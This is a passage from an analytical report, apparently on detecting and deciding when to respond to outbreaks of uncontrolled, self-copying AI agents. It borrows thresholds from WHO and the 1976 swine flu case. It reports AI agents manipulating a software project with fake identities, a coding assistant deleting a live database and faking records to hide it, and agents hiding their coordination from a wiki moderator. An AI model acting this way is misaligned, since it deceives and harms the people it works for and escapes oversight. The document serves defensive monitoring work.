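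Several reports can also come from a single observation. Members of the Conficker group complained that their research had appeared word for word in classified government briefings without credit. The Rendon Group points out that this is a security problem as well as a discourtesy, because someone may mistake the copy for independent confirmation and stop checking the original. If five organisations are all repeating one company's alert, the combined ratio is 6 and the probability is still 0.006%. A pool of evidence therefore needs to record who first observed each thing and in which records, even if most members can't see the observer's name.

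### Deciding in advance what to watch for

Analysts can avoid some of these mistakes by deciding what evidence to look for before an emergency. During the Cold War, US intelligence agencies listed things that an enemy would probably do before attacking, such as moving its forces, and then watched for them. They called this "indications and warning". In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, propose using it for AI. They define an indicator as a behaviour to watch for, and an indication as documented evidence that it has happened.

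They propose seven indicators but do not assign anyone to watch each one, so the last column below is an inference about who could do so in an outbreak.

| Indicator | What it means | Who might see it |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Secretly pursuing its own goal while appearing to follow instructions | Whoever can read the model's reasoning |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable people or weak oversight | The people it targets |
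| Deception | Creating false beliefs by lying or leaving things out | The people deceived, if they find out |
| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | Cloud companies, machine owners |
| Unauthorized resource acquisition | Obtaining access, tools or other resources beyond what it was allowed | Cloud companies, payment firms, victims |
| Goal misgeneralization | Competently pursuing the wrong goal in unfamiliar situations | The developer |
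| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually becoming less safe after release | Anyone who tests the model repeatedly |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues define warning levels from 0 to 5, without giving the indicators numerical scores. Level 1 covers behaviour seen only in research, and Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use. Level 3 includes cases where two or more indicators appear in the same system. The criteria for Level 4 include widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, deliberate concealment and measurable harm. At Level 5, the means of control have failed.

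In August, the Institute for Security and Technology applied the scale in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), rating the Hugging Face breach and two sets of incidents from AI testing at Level 2. In the case it considers most worrying, a Claude agent invented online identities to pressure a software project into accepting malicious code. The institute identified unauthorized resource acquisition, deception and manipulation in that case. Two such indicators would be enough for Level 3, and three in one case is a condition listed under Level 4. The institute chose Level 2 because the only indicator all the incidents shared was unauthorized resource acquisition. It is unclear whether a case must meet every condition listed for Level 4, and the UK AI Security Institute, which ran the test with the Claude agent, reported no evidence of harm. Two careful analysts could rate the same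 facts two levels apart, which would be a serious problem if the level determined who was alerted.

Counting indicators also repeats the error of treating related observations as independent. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe a coding assistant that deleted a company's live database in 2025, then created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the damage. They classify this as deception, self-preservation and scheming. But one attempt to cover up a mistake explains all three, so having three indicators does not make the case three times as alarming as a case with one.

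The proposal acknowledges that AI could escape control in ways nobody has anticipated, that dangerous systems may already be in wide use by Level 4, and that AI may act too fast for people to respond. For recognizing an outbreak, the bigger limitation is that none of the seven definitions mentions self-copying or a missing owner. Several indicators are also hard to observe without seeing the model's reasoning or having repeated access to the model. Responders would have neither for copies on machines they had not yet found. The institute plans to keep monitoring, but the proposal names nobody else to do so.

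*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) grades loss of control by severity and persistence. Persistence is closer to what matters in an outbreak, since a population of rogue AIs that survives repeated removal is more dangerous than one that stops when somebody closes an account.

The institute's method would be more useful for detecting outbreaks if its list were shorter and each item were assigned to a specific organization. Cloud companies could report suspended servers that nobody claims, payment firms could report businesses whose earnings nobody collects, and CERTs could report AI model files on machines whose owners did not install them. Each report would be nearly useless alone, so they would all have to go to the same place.

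### Errors in automated collection

Software could gather such reports far faster than volunteers can, but it can also introduce mistakes. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to turn news coverage into entries about AI incidents. Agents began posting on DseWiki in May 2026, but the two entries the monitor held about them in early September 2026 both gave the wrong year. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* dated the episode to spring 2024, and *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* dated its start to May 2023.

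The OECD labels the text of both entries as AI-generated and warns that it does not represent the organization's official views. The OECD may have corrected the entries since. But anyone using them as they stood would have calculated a discovery lag of more than three years from the 2023 date, instead of about 15 weeks, and anyone counting entries would have counted one episode twice. Both entries give the same figure of more than 15,000 edits and probably come from the same Reuters story.

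A wrong date could do more damage during an investigation, because investigators often match two sets of records by time. A cloud company that searched its 2023 logs for the DseWiki agents would have found nothing and might have told everyone else that its customers were not involved.

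## When to declare an emergency, and what waiting costs

Even if responders pooled their evidence, they would still have to decide how strong it must be before they act. An outbreak keeps growing while they wait for proof, but declaring an emergency needlessly also does harm. Public health officials have long faced this choice. Critics say they acted too late on COVID-19 in 2020 and too soon on swine flu in 1976.

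### Eight days in January 2020

In 2020, the highest level of alarm the World Health Organization (WHO) could declare was a "public health emergency of international concern". The WHO's director-general decides whether to declare one, on the advice of an expert committee. The committee met about the new coronavirus on 22 January 2020 and could not agree. It met again the next day, after Wuhan had announced new containment measures, and was still divided.

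WHO (2020) reported after these meetings that China had confirmed 557 cases and 17 deaths. The virus was spreading between people, and by a preliminary estimate each infected person infected 1.4 to 2.5 others. Several committee members still thought it was too early to declare an emergency because of the declaration's "restrictive and binary nature". The committee asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert and offered to meet again in about ten days.

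WHO's emergency committee met on 30 January 2020 and advised the director-general to declare an emergency, which he did. By then China had 7,711 confirmed and 12,167 suspected cases of COVID-19, and 18 other countries had 83 cases between them, according to WHO's *Statement on the second meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2020).

Confirmed cases had risen almost fourteenfold in a week, but testing had grown too. Make Medicines Affordable's *22 January 2020* (2020) notes that WHO was already citing the roll-out of testing in China on the day the committee first met. The committee's estimate also suggests that infections were rising more slowly than confirmed cases. If each person infects 2.5 others and each round of infection takes four days, infections multiply by about five in a week. Either the estimate was too low or much of the increase came from finding people who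 were already infected. WHO's two statements don't give the number of tests, so we can't tell which from the case counts alone.

Anyone counting hijacked computers would have the same problem. If responders find agents on 50 of the 1,000 machines they check, and a week later on 400 of 8,000, the count has risen eightfold but the share has stayed at 5%.

An independent panel that reviewed the COVID-19 pandemic said WHO could have declared the emergency on 22 January 2020, eight days before it did, according to The Week's *Covid catastrophe result of dithering, poor coordination* (2021). In its summary, *COVID-19 make it last pandemic* (2021), the panel called the notification and declaration procedures "much too slow" for a fast-moving virus. The panel also said that too many governments chose to "wait and see" after the declaration, and it called February 2020 "a lost month", according to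 Cyprus Mail's *WHO seeks greater powers to prevent future pandemics* (2021). An earlier declaration would have helped only if governments had acted on it, and their response to the actual one suggests that many would not have.

### A low bar for raising the alarm

The International Health Regulations, the treaty under which WHO declares emergencies, set a much lower bar for telling WHO that something is wrong. A government has to answer four questions about an event, which PAHO's *Risk assessment*, a guide from WHO's regional office for the Americas, lists:

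- Is its impact on public health serious?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. WHO can then dismiss the event, monitor it, offer help, inform other countries or, in rare cases, declare an emergency. A government can therefore report an event without deciding that it is an emergency.

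In *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues had the national offices responsible for notifying WHO, in 142 countries, use the questions to judge ten invented events. The typical office recognized four of the five events that an expert panel thought reportable, but correctly rejected only two of the four that the panel thought not reportable. That is a reasonable balance for an early step, because WHO can dismiss an unnecessary report with fairly little effort. The offices may be less forthcoming about real events, though, since Haustein and colleagues cite a WHO audit which found that they were not yet a major source of early information.

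A similar rule could work for AI agents because none of the four questions is about who is responsible. An agent copying itself between companies' computers would be unusual and likely to spread, so it would be reportable before anyone knew whether it had an owner.

In June 2024 WHO's member states added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", which has been in force since September 2025. The World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies* (2024) defines it as a communicable disease that requires rapid international action. The disease must also be spreading widely across several countries, causing more illness than their health systems can handle, and causing substantial social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing all three. Because high risk is enough, officials can declare a pandemic emergency before the worst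 harm occurs.

However, the 2020 committee had asked for a level below the existing alarm, and the new level is above it. The new level would not have helped members who thought the existing alarm was too strong for the evidence.

### A pandemic that never came

In February 1976, laboratories found that army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, had been infected with an influenza virus similar to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. The virus had spread to more than 200 recruits, but investigators found no cases in the surrounding communities. In March, a federal advisory committee recommended vaccinating the population, and President Gerald Ford agreed.

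According to *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006), the decision was hurried partly because manufacturers grew the vaccine in fertilized hens' eggs and had just finished that year's supply. They normally slaughtered the roosters at that point, and once they did, they could not have resumed production for several months. The memo proposing the program argued that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness".

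The program vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks, on a budget of $137 million, but the virus never spread. Officials monitoring vaccinated people found seemingly too many cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. This risk would have been small compared with the vaccine's benefits in a real pandemic, but there was no pandemic, and officials stopped the program on 16 December. Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* describes a lasting public backlash against flu vaccination.

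Sencer directed the Center for Disease Control (CDC) at the time and lost his job over the program, so he had reason to defend it. He and Millar say it is better to overreact than underreact when lives are at stake. But they concede that the decision to begin vaccinating on the evidence from Fort Dix deserves "serious question and debate".

One member of the advisory committee had wanted to make the vaccine and store it. Because of the roosters, production could not wait, but vaccination could have waited for a case outside Fort Dix. Officials feared that the virus would then spread faster than they could vaccinate people. That fear was reasonable, since 45 million vaccinations took ten weeks. They also knew that the 1918 flu had taken months to spread widely after an early outbreak at an army base. By the autumn of 1976, though, the virus had been absent for longer than that, which made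 the case for storing the vaccine much stronger.

### How likely an outbreak must be

A simple rule makes this trade-off explicit. Let p be the probability that an outbreak is real. C is the cost of acting when there is no outbreak, and L is the net loss that acting would prevent if there is one. Acting saves L with probability p and wastes C with probability 1 − p, so on average it is worthwhile when

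pL > (1 − p)C, or p > C/(C + L).

If C is 1 and L is 50, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. Responders should then act even if they are 97% sure there is no outbreak.

Doctors use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have a disease. *The threshold model revisited* credits the original model to Pauker and Kassirer. A person's threshold also implies how they weigh the two possible errors. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains that a 5% threshold implies that leaving the disease untreated is 19 times worse than treating someone unnecessarily. Likewise, a security chief who will act only when an outbreak is more likely than not treats a missed outbreak as no worse than a false alarm.

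In the earlier invented example, four independent observations from different companies raised the probability of an outbreak to 1.3%, and a fifth raised it to 7.2%. With a 2% threshold, the fifth observation would justify acting. But allowing for forgotten agents cut the 7.2% to about 0.1%, and at that probability acting would be justified only if L were at least about 1,000 times C. The decision may therefore depend more on whether somebody has thought of a harmless explanation than on the exact values of C and L.

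C should include lasting damage, such as the backlash after 1976 and any loss of trust in later warnings, though research on false alarms is mixed on how large that loss of trust would be. L depends on whether the action works, so a declaration that nobody acts on prevents no loss.

A very large L can make the rule seem to justify acting on almost anything. If an outbreak would be a million times worse than a false alarm, a one-in-a-million chance is enough to act. But a response team that followed this rule would act on many false alarms, and each one may do more harm than the last. Customers might tolerate one needless shutdown but would probably leave after the tenth. The team should consider the total harm it expects under its policy, including harm from false alarms, instead of treating each alarm as the only one.

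### What a delay costs

If a population doubles every d days, waiting t days multiplies it by 2^(t/d). OpenAI took nine days to link its agents to the Hugging Face breach, though those agents were not copying themselves to new computers. If a self-copying population doubled every two days, it would grow by a factor of 2^4.5, or about 22.6, in nine days, so an outbreak on 100 machines would reach about 2,260.

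The two-day doubling time is hypothetical, since nobody has measured how fast such a population would grow on the open internet. The same delay would multiply the population by 512 if it doubled every day, but only by two if it doubled every nine days.

Waiting for more evidence is worthwhile if it could prevent a needless response that would do more harm than the delay. Suppose an investigation will establish whether an outbreak is real, and an outbreak would do extra damage D in the meantime. Waiting avoids a loss of C if there is no outbreak and adds damage D if there is one, so it is better than acting immediately when p is below C/(C + D). This is the same formula as before, with D in place of L.

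Suppose an outbreak, if there is one, has done 1 unit of damage so far, equal to C, and that the damage grows with the population. Waiting two days would add 1 unit, so it would be better than declaring an emergency now if the probability of an outbreak is below 50%. Waiting nine days would add almost 22 units, so it would be better only if the probability is below about 4.4%. If responders think there is a 10% chance of an outbreak, they should wait for a two-day examination of a suspect disk, but not for a nine-day investigation.

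Real evidence is rarely so conclusive, and some of it couldn't change the decision. Suppose the probability of an outbreak is 30% and the threshold for acting is 2%. If a negative test result is five times as likely without an outbreak as with one, it would lower the probability only to about 8%. Responders would act whatever the result, so they should not wait for it.

Doubling also can't continue indefinitely, because few computers can run a large model and other defenders may already have secured many of those. The table assumes that only 1,000 machines are within reach and that growth slows as the agents occupy more of them.

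| Machines infected at the start | After nine days with no limit | After nine days with a limit of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 226 | 186 |
| 100 | 2,263 | 715 |
| 500 | 11,314 | 958 |

With 10 machines infected, the limit makes little difference yet. At 500, the population less than doubles in nine more days, so waiting for better evidence leads to far fewer new infections. The delay adds the most machines, 615, in the middle case.

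However, responders could easily be wrong about the limit. If agents switched to a smaller model that ran on cheaper hardware, they could spread to many more machines. The harm may also keep increasing after the population stops growing, because agents can still steal data or earn money on the machines they already have.

### Rating growth instead of harm

Existing scales for cyberattacks mostly rate harm. Britain's highest category is for attacks that cause sustained disruption to essential services or affect national security, with severe economic or social consequences or loss of life. The US government's scale, introduced in 2016, rates incidents from 0 to 5 by their actual or likely effect on matters such as public safety and the economy. Services Australia similarly rated the Medicare breach by the harm to data and classed its impact as low.

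These scales work well for deciding which victim needs help first, but less well for rating a threat that is spreading and has done little damage so far. Suppose ransomware has shut down one hospital, while agents that nobody controls are running on 200 computers and slowing them slightly. The hospital deserves a higher rating for harm. But if the number of agents doubles every two days with nothing to limit them, they will be on more than 50,000 computers in 16 days.

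An outbreak would meet a threshold based on growth and loss of control if new copies kept appearing on different owners' machines and attempts to stop them had failed. A fast conventional worm such as WannaCry would also meet this threshold, but that is a minor drawback because such a worm deserves a quick response too.

Disagreement about growth is a harder problem. In Haustein and colleagues' study, the national offices split almost evenly on ten of the judgments they made using the four questions, and five of those ten concerned the risk of international spread. A vague rule about "rapid growth" would probably produce the same disagreement. Analysts could agree more easily on a numerical test, such as whether the share of checked machines with agents on them has doubled in a week.

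Loss of control is also hard to judge from outside. When Hugging Face shut out its intruder in July 2026, it did not know that OpenAI could switch the agents off. A responder in that position can't assume either way about whether someone is able to stop the agents.

### When officials do not know who attacked

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of "Robot Insurgency", an exercise in which the research organisation RAND put people in roughly this position. About 50 participants played senior US officials advising the president. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and most of the rest were policy analysts. In the scenario, a huge cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it.

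The participants favored very different responses depending on who they thought was responsible. If China had launched the attack, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese moves, for example around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before the AI spread. They thought the United States could hardly mobilize against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time.

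The participants also looked for "no-regret" steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots and vehicles. The threshold rule helps explain why such steps can come first, because the relevant probability for each step is the combined probability of all the explanations under which it would help.

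Suppose officials think there is a 60% chance that China is responsible, a 30% chance that terrorists are, and a 10% chance that a rogue AI is. Isolating an infected data centre helps in all three cases, so officials can do it before they know who is responsible. Retaliating against China makes sense only if China is responsible. If mistaken retaliation would do five times as much harm as justified retaliation would prevent, the probability that China is responsible would have to be above 5/6, or about 83%, to justify retaliating, so 60% is not enough.

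Shutting down a data centre is not quite a "no-regret" action, because its customers lose it needlessly if it turns out to be clean. The participants were unsure which systems the government could shut down and what the wider effects would be. Fear of further attacks also pushed them towards more aggressive and disruptive action, which is sensible if it prevents those attacks but makes a mistake more harmful.

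In the exercise, participants learned a week later that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. Real officials might wait much longer or never get so clear an answer. The attack was obvious from the start, so the exercise provides little evidence about how officials would treat a few servers that were behaving oddly but had harmed nobody. The exercise is better evidence that officials would want to know who was responsible before choosing their largest responses.

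### Starting with steps that can be undone

In January 2020, WHO's committee was reluctant to choose between declaring a full emergency and declaring none. Responders to a possible AI outbreak can take smaller steps, each with its own threshold. The costs in this table are invented and use the same units as before.

| Step | Cost if needless (C) | Net loss prevented in an outbreak (L) | Act above |
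|---|---|---|---|
| Keep logs and copy a suspect disk | 0.005 | 10 | 0.05% |
| Pause one test or suspend one server | 0.1 | 10 | 1% |
| Isolate a data centre | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Shut down networks across a country | 200 | 300 | 40% |

Responders usually need less evidence to take steps they can quickly undo, because a mistake does harm only until they correct it. By this reasoning, there was a case for pausing OpenAI's hacking test on 27 June even if nobody thought a breach was likely. Responders can also restart a suspended server within minutes, whereas wiping it destroys the customer's work and the evidence.

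Copying a disk is the only step in the table worth taking at the 0.1% probability in the forgotten-agent example. The copy may also provide evidence that justifies a larger step. In that example, finding the same agent's files on a stranger's hijacked machine raised the probability to about 50%, far above the threshold for isolating a data centre. But when responders consider a larger step, L should include only the loss that the smaller steps would not already prevent.

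Temporary measures can be hard to end once important people have committed to them. Sencer and Millar write that making the 1976 program a presidential initiative made it harder to change or stop. Responders could set an expiry date when they suspend a server or isolate a network, so that somebody has to justify extending the measure.

A step that is easy to undo can still do harm if it warns the agents. Agents that notice one of their servers going offline might hide or copy themselves elsewhere, just as the agents on the German wiki moved their messages when a moderator began deleting pages. Copying a disk or saving logs from outside the machine is less likely to alert them, which is another reason to do it first.
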